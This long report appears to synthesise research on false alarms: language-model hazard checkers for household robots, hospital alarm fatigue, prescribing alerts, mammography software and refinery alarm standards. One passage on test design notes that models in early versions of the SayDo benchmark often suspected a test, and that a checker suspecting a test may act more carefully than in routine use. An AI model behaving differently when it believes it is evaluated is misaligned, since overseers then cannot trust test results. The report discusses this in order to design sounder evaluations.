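Mullen and colleagues did not measure a false-positive rate, because the simulator's own scenes contained odd arrangements that GPT-4 also flagged. On a real robot, the method found 83% of the hazards in 20 trials. Much of the difference came from the first stage, which often failed to detect spills and could not distinguish rotten food from fresh. The lists also left out important details, such as whether a box on the living-room floor was in a corner, where it is harmless, or in a doorway, where it can trip someone.

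### Long lists and irrelevant details

Adding true information can make a checker worse. Chakraborty and colleagues added general properties to their lists, such as "flammable" or "breakable", which described the objects but did not mean that anything was wrong. The precision of Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) fell from 0.92 to 0.79, while recall rose from 0.95 to 0.97. Llama 3.2 11B (2024) fell further, from 0.86 to 0.64. Stronger models were hardly affected. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.93.

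Crowded scenes may have a similar effect. In *Autonomous VR-Based Risk Detection for Situational Awareness in Dangerous Settings* (2026), GPT-4o looked for 19 hazards in a virtual building. It missed one, a gas cylinder hidden behind another object, and made four false reports. Two of these mislabelled real hazards, and the other two described hazards that were not there, including a container of flammable liquid. All five errors occurred where objects stood close together, but so few errors are only weak evidence that crowding was the cause.

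None of these experiments varied the length of the list while keeping the hazard the same, so they can't show whether a checker would miss the towel more often among 29 entries than among 13. A team could test this fairly easily by taking reports from 140 kitchens, each with one staged hazard, and adding harmless entries until the lists contain 13, 29, 100 or 300. The hazard should appear at random positions, in case the checker misses more in the middle or at the end. The same kitchens can be used for every length because a model, unlike a human volunteer, can read each version of a report without remembering the others.

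If long lists cause misses, the software can give the checker one entry at a time. That removes the effect of length but hides hazards that arise from combinations of changes. A stool that has moved to the counter and a knife that has moved near the counter's edge may each seem harmless, but together they put the knife within a toddler's reach. One compromise is to send the entries for each part of the room together.

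Test lists should also look like ordinary work, because a checker that suspects a test may be more careful than it would be in routine use. In early versions of *SayDo*, models that met a hazard straight away often suspected a test. The finished benchmark has 11 tasks in laboratories and a family kitchen. Its instructions never mention the hazard, and the clue is in a detail such as a label, a sample record or the layout of the scene, surrounded by mundane notes.

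### Testing the model in use

The newest large models with scores in these studies, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025. Current models are much more capable, so a false-alarm rate measured on GPT-4o is weak evidence about a checker that a manufacturer would install now. The 2026 results are for HD-Guard and small models that could run on a robot. Chakraborty and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-2B (2026) recognised 22% of the hazardous laboratory scenes in their test set without special training. After they trained it to list the objects before deciding and to focus on the relevant part of the image, it recognised 69%, with a precision of 98%. On a small set of real photographs, it recognised one of 13 hazards before the training and seven after it.

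Recorded data makes it easy to test each new model. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) compares models on the same recorded robot runs, so differences in their scores can't come from differences in what the robots did. The drawback is that a model's warning can't change what the robot does next. This matters little for a change report, which is produced after the task is over.

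A manufacturer can therefore keep a fixed set of reports, some with staged hazards and many without, and rerun the test whenever the model or prompt changes. Each run should measure hazard recall and the number of harmless entries passed on. The set should also include hazards that the detector left off its report, so that the final recall counts misses from both stages.

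## Hospital studies of alarms and alerts

Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing, blood pressure or blood oxygen crosses a limit, or when a sensor stops working. Nurses hear bad alarms for years, whereas laboratory volunteers hear them for about an hour, so hospitals are the best place to look for long-term effects. But causes are hard to establish there, because a busy shift or a very sick patient affects both the number of alarms and how quickly staff respond.

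### A month of alarms in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, which is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

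Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms of six audible types, all for abnormal heart rhythms. They could see all seven traces of the heart's electrical activity, while the bedside screen showed only two, and they also used blood pressure and oxygen readings where these helped. On 300 alarms that two of them judged separately, they agreed 95% of the time. Of the 12,671 alarms, 88.8% were false.

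| Alarm | Number | False |
|---|---|---|
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | 158 | 32% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,861 | 87% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 95% |
| Pause (three seconds without a beat) | 2,239 | 88% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (very slow rhythm) | 1,260 | 97% |

One patient accounted for 5,725 of these alarms, or 45%. The monitor failed to count this patient's heartbeats because the electrical signal from the limbs was weak, although the chest electrode gave a usable signal. Even if all of this patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were also false.

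Another patient had a long-standing irregular heartbeat with an average rate of 130 to 135 beats per minute. The hospital's standard limit was 130, and nobody changed it. The monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

The nurses judged only events that had set off an alarm, so the study can't show how many emergencies the monitors missed. In the terms used for change reports, it measured precision but not recall.

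### Why the published percentages differ

Reviews give different ranges for the share of hospital alarms that are needless. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* cites 72% to 99%, and *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* cites 85% to 99%. Both ranges include both false alarms and true but unimportant ones. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives a similar range, 86% to 99.5%, but describes all of these alarms as false.

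The share of alarms that are false can be well below the share that need no treatment. In the San Francisco study, 87% of the 3,861 ventricular tachycardia alarms were false, but 99.7% needed no treatment. Of the 502 true alarms, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode by itself. Only 12 of the other 168 lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment.

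Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, called an alarm valid if it correctly described the patient's condition. They called it actionable if it was valid and led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. They avoided the words "true" and "false" because studies use them differently.

| Alarms | Invalid or false | Nonactionable |
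|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, ventricular tachycardia | 87% | 99.7% |
| Philadelphia, children's intensive care | 24% | 87% |
| Philadelphia, children's ward | 61% | 99% |

ECRI (2015), a US nonprofit that evaluates medical devices, described 86.7% of intensive care alarms and 99.0% of ward alarms in the Philadelphia research as "false". It counted an alarm as false unless the alarm was both valid and actionable. A reader who took "false" to mean that the monitor was wrong would overestimate its errors in intensive care more than threefold.

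The same confusion could easily arise with robots. In setting A's kitchen report, 66% of the entries are false, but 97% are needless.

The share of alarms that are actionable also varies by type of ward. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) found that it ranged from under 1% to 26% in adult intensive care and from 20% to 36% on adult wards, and was 1% on a children's ward. The review's discussion section gives the nonactionable share as 74% to 99%, but this range omits the adult wards. Including them lowers the bottom of the range to 64%.

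Studies also differ in whether they count technical alarms, such as those for a loose sensor. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) counted 396,011 alarms over two months in three Swedish emergency departments, and 86% were technical. The Philadelphia percentages above exclude technical alarms.

Counting silent alarms has a similar effect on the totals. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites 150 to 400 alarms per intensive care patient per day, while *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites about 820. The San Francisco figure of 187 per bed would be about 1,250 if it included silent messages.

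The label "nonactionable" also covers some alarms that were worth checking. If a nurse looks in on a patient after a valid alarm and decides to wait, the alarm counts as nonactionable, although looking was sensible. Similarly, it is worthwhile for someone checking a robot's report to open a picture of a towel on a hob, even if they find that the hob is cold and disconnected. A team that labels entries only by whether someone acted will undervalue entries like this.

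### Whether needless alarms slow the response

Bonafide and colleagues looked for alarm fatigue by filming 36 nurses and 40 children for 210 hours. Up to six cameras in each room covered the patient, the monitor, and every door and window. When a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, the researchers timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in. They compared this response time with the number of nonactionable alarms for the same child in the previous two hours.

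| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Alarms timed | Half answered within | Three-quarters answered within | Response time from statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 2.8 min |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 5.3 min |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.5 min |
| Ward, 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 17.8 min | 7.7 min |
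| Ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 22.4 min | 11.5 min |
| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 57.6 min | 15.6 min |

In intensive care, nurses responded more slowly at each step up in the number of needless alarms. On the ward, after 80 or more needless alarms, nurses answered half of the alarms within 8.3 minutes, faster than in the other two groups, but took almost an hour or longer to answer a quarter of them. The slower modelled time therefore reflects some very long delays. These may have come from only a few children, because the researchers chose the cut-off of 80 to pick out the 5% of patients with the most alarms.

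The study was too small to adjust for the nurse's workload or for the child's age and illness. A nurse with a second, sicker patient might respond slowly for reasons unrelated to fatigue. A nurse who has watched a healthy-looking toddler kick off the same sensor all morning has good reason to finish another task before checking again. That nurse has learned that this child's alarms are often false, and may be as alert as ever to other patients' alarms.

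Bonafide's group then ran a larger study on a children's ward. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reports that the team filmed 100 patients and 38 nurses for 551 hours. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable. With more data, the researchers could examine several influences on response time together. The number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours no longer affected response time, but other factors did.

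| Faster response | Time | Comparison | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 min | Other alarms | 10.4 min |
| Nurse had one patient | 3.5 min | Nurse had more than two | 10.6 min |
| Nurse had under a year's experience | 4.4 min | A year or more | 8.8 min |
| Child was on the complex care service | 5.3 min | Was not | 11.1 min |
| An earlier alarm had needed intervention | 5.5 min | Had not | 10.7 min |
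| No family in the room | 6.3 min | Family present | 11.7 min |

Bonafide and colleagues think that nurses judge intuitively how likely an alarm is to be an emergency. Most of the table fits this explanation. A parent in the room can call for help, and a child who needed treatment earlier may need it again. The effect of experience is harder to interpret, because years of needless alarms may have dulled experienced nurses' responses, or these nurses may be better at recognising which alarms can wait. Response times alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and 50 actionable alarms are too few to show whether experienced nurses made dangerous mistakes more often.

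Studies of adults have found small effects. In one described by Paine and colleagues, nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to respond to those with the fewest. The number of false alarms made no difference, so total workload may have caused the delay.

In the Swedish emergency departments, someone confirmed severe alarms on the monitor after a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones after a median of 132 seconds. The results of Johansson and colleagues imply that 100 more alarms an hour would add less than a second to the median for severe alarms and about 21 seconds to the median for less severe ones. Hours with more alarms probably also had more patients, so even the 21 seconds may not be due to the alarms.

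Nurses sometimes ignore alarms for reasons other than fatigue. *Nurses failed to respond to nearly 70% of alarms in pediatric unit* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a study in which observers followed nine nurses. The nurses chose not to respond to 67% of alarms, most often because of "reassuring clinical context", such as a medical team already in the room.

Together, these studies support the claim that nurses sort alarms by risk more strongly than the claim that repeated needless alarms make them inattentive. That is encouraging for change reports, because software can supply the context people use to sort. An entry could include whether the hob was on, and the report could put possible fires in their own category, as hospital monitors do with lethal heart rhythms. The category would need strict limits, because it would lose its value as a warning if it held many entries about harmless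 towels.

### What counts as alert fatigue

Researchers also disagree about how to recognise fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of computer alerts to clinicians. Only one review gave an operational definition of alert fatigue, meaning a rule for deciding whether it is present, and it used the number of alerts. By that measure, a hospital that switched off half its alerts would halve its alert fatigue, even if clinicians paid no more attention to the rest.

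Twelve of the reviews reported the number of alerts, and ten reported the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismissed or did not follow. Only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers mostly studied alarm fatigue with questionnaires and observation. Questionnaires measure how tired of alarms people feel, which may differ from how they respond to them. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses in Germany and found no significant difference in alarm fatigue scores between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer.

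Ray and colleagues propose a behavioural measure of alarm fatigue: a statistically significant and lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes such as workload. They present this as an idea to test, since no study has yet validated it.

The measure would suit a company whose staff check change reports. The company could stage hazards that pose no real danger during a checker's first month, count how many the checker acts on, and repeat this six months later. It would need to stage enough hazards to distinguish a real decline from chance. If a checker acted on 18 of 20 hazards at first and 12 of 20 later, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 15. With 36 of 40 and 24 of 40, it would very rarely arise by chance. The company should also record how often checkers rightly dismiss harmless entries, because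 someone who opens fewer entries each month may only be getting better at the job.

### Fewer alarms and missed events

Hospitals have reduced alarms in several ways, but this is easy to do if nobody counts the events that monitors then miss. A review by Paine and colleagues found eight studies of practical changes up to 2015, and only five of them measured safety. The table shows six results from the review.

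| Change | Effect on alarms | Check for missed events |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen limit of 85% instead of 90% | 61% fewer | Oxygen stayed low for over a minute in 6% of patients instead of 2% |
| 15-second delay, simulated with data from the same trial | Similar reduction | Would have delayed detection of sudden, severe drops |
| Wider limits and new priority levels on a heart unit | 89% fewer audible alarms | No increase in adverse events |
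| Package on a children's ward | 180 to 40 per patient per day | No missed acute deterioration |
| New electrodes every day | 46% fewer | None reported |
| Disposable wires instead of reusable ones | 29% fewer alarms for lead faults | No adverse outcomes |

The oxygen limit is the clearest example of how a hospital can miss harm if it counts only alarms, because a randomised trial tested that one change. The lower limit cut alarms by three-fifths, but about four more patients in every 100 had low oxygen for over a minute. Nurses probably stepped in later because the monitor alerted them later.

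Alarm delays work because many problems end by themselves. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, 67% of lower-priority oxygen alarms stopped without anyone silencing them. But the monitor's log did not show whether a baby had recovered unaided or a nurse had given more oxygen. A hospital needs to know this before adding a delay, because the delay would also postpone the nurse's help.

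Wider alarm limits work like a stricter threshold and lose some recall, but new electrodes and better wires can remove false alarms without making the monitor miss real events. Similarly, a household robot could clean its camera lens, turn on a light or film the hob from another angle before raising its threshold. In San Francisco, the nurse scientists could settle 94% of the alarms by looking at all seven heart traces, which suggests that a second view can be very useful when the first is poor.

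The children's ward combined wider alarm limits, alarm delays, daily electrode changes and earlier removal of monitors from children who no longer needed them, so its result can't show which of these helped. Its finding of no missed deterioration is also weak evidence of safety if few children deteriorated.

A hospital can also set alarm limits for each patient. For the San Francisco patient with 211 alarms an hour, Drew and colleagues suggest a heart-rate limit of 150 and a silent message for the known irregular rhythm. *Interventions to address alarm fatigue of critical care nurses* (Stirner, Rester and colleagues, 2026) includes 11 studies that adjusted limits in this way, but they combined the adjustment with other changes, so its separate effect is unknown.

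Stirner and colleagues reviewed 17 studies and report that alarm fatigue fell in 12 of them. Seven of those 12 measured possible causes of fatigue, such as the number of alarms, rather than fatigue directly. Only three studies found a statistically significant reduction in fatigue, and in three studies the total number of alarms rose. The review sorts outcomes into fatigue and its causes, with no category for missed events.

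The robot equivalent of setting alarm limits for each patient would be setting a threshold for each object. If a shiny kettle causes a false entry after almost every task, the software could require stronger evidence before listing it again. The designer should restrict this to the kind of error that recurs. The software could fairly safely ignore changes in the kettle's reflection, but if it ignored the kettle altogether, it would also fail to report that the kettle is now beside the sink with its cord in the water.

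The best machine-learning filter in the PhysioNet contest suppressed 88% of false alarms, but also 8% of true ones. The contest counted missed events, but it used recordings, so no nurses took part and no patient's care could change. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* found that only eight of 69 publications included a study with users, and none of the studies that reported the number of participants had more than 15.

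One research group in that review looked for combinations of alarms that tend to come before a patient's heart or breathing stops, though each alarm may mean little by itself. A change report could use the same idea to flag the stool and the knife that together put a toddler in danger. However, the hospital researchers had records of real emergencies to learn from, and a robot maker would have very few.

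A strict threshold can still improve safety when the alternative is no monitoring. Paine and colleagues describe a ward that began monitoring every patient's oxygen, with wide limits and delays that kept alarms to four per patient per day. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges. Similarly, a household that would never read 29 entries may be safer with a three-entry report than with none.

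### Prescribing alerts

When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or an unsuitable dose. The doctor can follow the alert or override it. These alerts resemble entries on a change report more closely than bedside alarms do, because each alert is a written message about one item and usually gives a reason.

Doctors override many medication alerts. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) found override rates of 49% to 96% in earlier studies. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) found that doctors had overridden about 53% of alerts. It also reviewed a sample of those overrides and judged about 53% of them appropriate. The override rate alone therefore reveals little, because it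 counts appropriate and inappropriate overrides alike.

| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% | about 6% |
| Patient's kidney function | 78% | 12% | about 69% |

The last column is the share of alerts that doctors overrode multiplied by the share of those overrides that were inappropriate. Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts equally often, but nearly all of the allergy overrides were appropriate and most of the kidney overrides were not. A hospital that removed alerts based on their override rates would treat the two kinds alike and lose many useful warnings about kidney function.

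Ray and colleagues point out that the remedy for overridden alerts depends on why doctors override them. If doctors override every kind of alert at a similarly high rate, fatigue is a plausible explanation, and fewer, more specific alerts may help. If they wrongly dismiss one particular kind, they may not realise how serious it is, so a clearer explanation could work better than a stricter threshold.

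A perfect checker would dismiss 28 of the 29 entries in setting A's kitchen report, an override rate of 97%, while a careless checker who dismissed everything would have a rate of 100%. To tell them apart, the manufacturer has to review some of the dismissed entries, and it should do so separately for each kind of hazard.

Prescribing alerts often appear in the middle of an order, and the doctor may have to dismiss them to continue. Some overrides may reflect impatience with the interruption, which a change report read after the task would avoid.

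### Computer marks on mammograms

The closest hospital parallel to a change report is software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer. The radiologist normally reads the images first and then reviews the marks one by one. The marks make no sound, and the evidence for each is on the screen.

Cancer is about as rare among screened women as hazards are among the objects in the kitchen. If 4 in 1,000 women have a detectable cancer and the software makes one false mark per woman, the radiologist reviews about 250 false marks for each cancer.

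The early computer-aided detection software had little benefit in practice. Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, followed seven US centres that introduced it. Radiologists then recalled 12.8% of women without cancer for further tests, up from 9.8%, and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. They still found about 4.2 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, the same as before.

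Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) studied newer digital equipment in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without the software, which marks suspicious areas. Those who worked both ways detected 83% of cancers with the software and 90% without it. They may have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that an area was healthy. The study did not assign the software at random, so other differences between the screenings could also explain the gap.

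More recent AI did better in MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of more than 105,000 women. The AI scored each screening for risk. One radiologist read most of the low-risk images, and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two radiologists, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. Cancers that came to light between screenings, which are a direct check for misses, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

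The trial can't show how much the marks themselves contributed, because the AI also decided how many people read each image. Combining marks with this kind of allocation is still a promising design for change reports. The software could assign two checkers to a kitchen with a high hazard score and one to a kitchen with a low score, so that more people check where they are most likely to find something. However, MASAI's readers were trained specialists with a duty to look at every image, and a householder has neither the training nor the duty.

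### Sound, shifts and shared responsibility

Hospital response times do not show how long a checker would take to read a report. A nurse who takes ten minutes to respond may be treating someone in another room, while a checker who opens a report already has the entries in front of them. Alarms also burden hospital staff with noise. Staff in the Swedish departments described open areas where everyone heard the beeping from other teams' patients, and some said it exhausted them. Grouping entries on a silent list can spare people much of this noise, but it does not make a long list more interesting.

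Hospital and household exposure differ more in timing than in amount. The two larger Swedish departments had 17 to 18 alarms per nurse per hour, or roughly 140 in an eight-hour shift. A household that ran the kitchen robot three times a day at setting A would receive 87 entries a day, in three batches. Nobody has studied whether months of such batches tire people the way a shift full of alarms may.

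In the Swedish interviews, almost all the staff felt that the whole team shared responsibility for alarms, and a physician described alarms that went on beeping because each person thought they were someone else's problem. This problem does not depend on sound, so it could also arise when a robot sends its report to two phones and each adult assumes that the other has checked the hob. The report should therefore go to one named person, and to the other only if the first has not opened it within a set time.

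## Process plants and accident investigations

The hospital projects mostly adjusted alarms that already existed. Refineries and chemical plants also have written standards for deciding whether an alarm should exist at all. In these plants, a few control-room operators monitor a very large number of measurements, and software sounds an alarm when one of them crosses its limit. The main documents are the American standard ISA-18.2 (2009), the international standard IEC 62682 (2014) and EEMUA 191, a guide that an English association of equipment users first published in 1999.

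### Every alarm needs a response

Under the ISA-18.2 definition, given in VanCamp's *Alarm Management By the Numbers*, an alarm notifies the operator of an equipment malfunction, process deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. A message that a pump has started on schedule does not meet this definition, even though it is correct, and neither does a reminder about a fault that is waiting for the maintenance crew.

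Plants apply the definition through a process called rationalisation, in which a team of specialists reviews each possible alarm. *Gas Well Blowout and Fire at Pryor Trust Well 1H-9* (2019), an accident report by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), summarises the ISA-18.2 procedure. Possible alarms come from sources such as hazard analyses, past incidents and operating procedures. The team keeps an alarm only if it meets the definition and doesn't duplicate another. The team then sets the alarm's limit and priority and writes down what the operator should do.

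The designer of a change report could review each kind of entry in the same way. "Cloth touching the hob" passes, because someone should move the cloth before the hob is next used. "Plate back in the cupboard" fails because it requires no action, but it can go in a separate log for anyone looking for the plate.

In setting A's kitchen report, this review would drop the nine harmless changes and any false entries describing harmless changes, such as a kettle that looks different in evening light. If four of the 19 false entries described something dangerous, the report would shrink from 29 entries to five. Any fixed list of hazards will miss those nobody thought to include, so the team should draw on records of home fires and injuries as well as its own ideas.

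A full review takes a lot of work. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, suggests that an existing plant may start with its "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and needlessly. VanCamp says that in many plants, ten sources out of thousands produce about 80% of the alarms. A robot's log could reveal similar sources, such as a shiny kettle or a sofa that the map splits into pieces.

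The guidance also suggests replaying the past month's or year's alarms to see how many would have remained after a proposed change. A robot company can do the same with its own logs.

### Targets for alarm rates

The IChemE Safety Centre collects the standards' targets for large plants with a central control room.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
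| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | over 2.5% |
| Share of alarms at low, medium and high priority | about 80%, 15% and 5% | |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten new alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five do. An average can hide floods. In an example from VanCamp, a plant averages 16.5 alarms an hour, not far above the limit of 12, but the rate is unacceptable for long periods. A robot company should look at its longest reports as well as the average length.

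The target of one alarm in ten minutes reflects the work that each alarm creates. Chemical Engineering's *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* lists the operator's steps as noticing the alarm, investigating it, choosing an action, carrying it out and checking that it worked. At one alarm in ten minutes, the operator can generally do all this without neglecting other duties.

Little experimental evidence supports the exact numbers. VanCamp, who works for a maker of control systems and votes on the ISA-18.2 committee, writes that the targets rest largely on the experience of the companies on the committees and that the targets need more research.

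Some of that research was done at Louisiana State University, where students handled 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms in ten minutes. According to Control Design's *The Keys to Operator Performance*, they performed about the same with up to ten alarms and worse with 20. Uhack (2010), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, calls the drop between 10 and 20 severe. A paper on the experiment with the same title recommends no more than one alarm a minute.

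These results support the flood limit better than the everyday target, since students did as well with ten alarms as with one. They don't show that the everyday target is too strict, though, because an operator has to keep responding to alarms for a whole shift while doing other work.

Experienced operators may be able to handle more alarms. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes a follow-up study that gave refinery operators and pipeline controllers 15 to 30 alarms every ten minutes for an hour at a time. Control Global's *How to Build a Better Operator* reports that operators were only slightly better than students at ten alarms in ten minutes but twice as fast at 20. David Strobhar of the Center for Operator Performance, which sponsored the research, called ten a very conservative number. He thought 20 to 25 might be workable with better operators and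 displays.

At 20 alarms in ten minutes, students in the experiment performed about 40% better when the screen grouped alarms by priority than when it listed them by time, according to Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*. Yet operators often say they prefer time order. A robot company that asked householders which layout they liked could therefore choose the worse one.

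Another experiment, reported in Stanton's *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, varied the pace of alarms separately from the share that people had to detect. That share was 2%, 6% or 10%, and an alarm appeared every one, four or eight seconds. The pace affected detection, but the share did not. This is encouraging for change reports, because readers set their own pace and one dangerous entry in 29 is about 3%, which is within the range tested. The experiment is weak evidence about homes where only one entry in 1,450 is dangerous, because that share is far below 2%.

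The plant targets should not become limits for change reports. Setting A's 29 entries would count as a flood if they were alarms, but the checker can work through a list one entry at a time. The priority split also transfers badly. If a robot marked 5% of its entries as high priority, every 29-entry report would have one or two. In a home where one task in 50 leaves a real hazard, that would be about 72 high-priority entries for each hazard. Most reports should have no high-priority entries.

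Plants have trouble keeping to the recommended split between alarm priorities. *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods* (Guy, 2016), an undergraduate dissertation, analysed plant records and found that the share of high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the recommended level. When so many alarms are marked urgent, the label gives an operator little help in choosing which to deal with first.

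### Deadbands and delays

A measurement that hovers around its limit can set off the same alarm repeatedly, which engineers call chattering. A deadband prevents this by using different limits for starting and clearing the alarm. For example, a tank alarm might sound when the tank is 80% full and clear only when the level falls below 77%. An off-delay keeps the alarm active until the reading has been normal for a set time. Neither method delays the first alarm, but a deadband that is too wide can leave an alarm active long after the problem is over.

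An on-delay sounds the alarm only if the reading stays abnormal for a set time. This removes brief false alarms but delays every true alarm.

Suppose that splashing in a tank pushes the level reading over its limit 100 times a day. Half of these false readings end within ten seconds, half of the rest end in the next ten, and so on. When a pump fails to stop, the tank overflows 90 seconds after the level crosses the limit, and the operator needs 60 of those seconds to prevent it. These figures are invented to illustrate a general pattern.

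| On-delay | False alarms per day | Time left when a true alarm sounds | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 s | 30 s |
| 10 s | 50 | 80 s | 20 s |
| 20 s | 25 | 70 s | 10 s |
| 30 s | 12 or 13 | 60 s | None |
| 40 s | 6 | 50 s | 10 s too late |

The first ten seconds of delay remove 50 false alarms without causing any more overflows. Going from 30 to 40 seconds removes only about six more, and the operator can no longer stop the tank from overflowing. A designer therefore has to know how fast the danger develops before choosing a delay. A designer who counted only false alarms would always favour a longer delay, and the same is true for hospital oxygen alarms.

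The nearest equivalent in a change report is to require evidence from several views. Suppose the robot films each object three times. In any one view, an unchanged object has a 10% chance of looking changed, and a changed object has an 80% chance. If the robot lists every object that looks changed in at least one view, the kitchen report includes 99% of changes and about 51 false entries. If it requires at least two views, the report includes 90% of changes and about five false entries.

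False entries would fall less if the views shared a source of error, such as the same patch of sunlight. A more serious problem is that the robot may see the towel only once before leaving the kitchen. The entry would then never appear, whereas a late alarm still sounds eventually. The robot should go back for another look at a possible hazard, and if it can't, it should list the hazard as unconfirmed.

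A deadband would help with repeated reports. If a towel's score hovers around the threshold, the towel could appear in one report and be missing from the next although nobody has touched it. With a deadband, the software could keep the entry until the score falls well below the threshold.

Even with a perfect detector, a change report can omit a hazard that is still present. If the robot leaves a towel on the hob at breakfast and nobody moves it, the lunchtime report will omit the towel because it did not change during the lunchtime task. A plant alarm stays active while the condition that triggered it lasts. A change report should likewise carry a hazardous entry forward until the robot or a person confirms that the danger has gone.

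### Grouping and temporary suppression

One fault can set off many alarms. In VanCamp's example, a pump stops and the operator receives separate alarms for the pump, low flow and low pressure. The best alarm system would give only the alarm that leads most quickly to the right action.

A change report can merge related entries in the same way. If a shelf collapses, "shelf fell, 12 items on the floor" is more useful than 13 separate lines. When a box disappears from a warehouse shelf, the software could attach doubtful changes in the neighbouring boxes to that entry. But merging can hide a hazard, as when "ten kitchen items moved" covers nine plates and the towel on the hob, so a hazardous entry should keep its own line.

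Suppression hides an alarm that the operator doesn't need at the moment. Software can hide the alarm automatically based on what the plant is doing, or an operator can hide it by hand for a limited time, which engineers call shelving. Guy estimated that targeted suppression could cut alarm rates by up to 30%. The 2024 edition of EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* has a section on when to allow shelving and another on who may authorise suppression.

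A robot could suppress reports of changes that its task should produce, such as plates in the cupboard after it clears the table. The rule should specify the destination as well as the object, so that the robot still reports a plate on the hob. A householder could also shelve entries about the kettle's reflection for a week, after which they would return automatically.

### Alarm floods and disabled alarms

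Accident investigations can show how a warning system might contribute to harm, often in more detail than an experiment, but they can't show how frequently this happens. Investigators study the shift that ended in an explosion, not the many shifts on which operators coped with just as many alarms. They also rarely learn about accidents that an alarm filter or delay prevented.

In the last 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994, two operators received 275 alarms, or about one every two and a half seconds. This is a well-known example of an alarm flood. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, concludes that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective.

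Other failures mattered too. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and the screens gave no overview of the process. The company had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms might have helped the operators find the problem, but the investigation can't show that they would have prevented the explosion.

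Without an overview, someone who reads a change report with 40 separate entries after a shelf collapses may not realise that the entries have one cause. A plan of the room with every change marked would make the cause easier to see.

At Pryor Trust, a gas well in Oklahoma, a blowout and fire killed five workers on 22 January 2018. Gas had been entering the well for hours, and two successive drillers missed the signs. The CSB found from the rig's data that someone had turned off the entire alarm system 14 hours before the blowout. Apart from 20 seconds the next morning, it stayed off until then. The company that supplied the data had never compiled such a record before and warned that it might contain errors.

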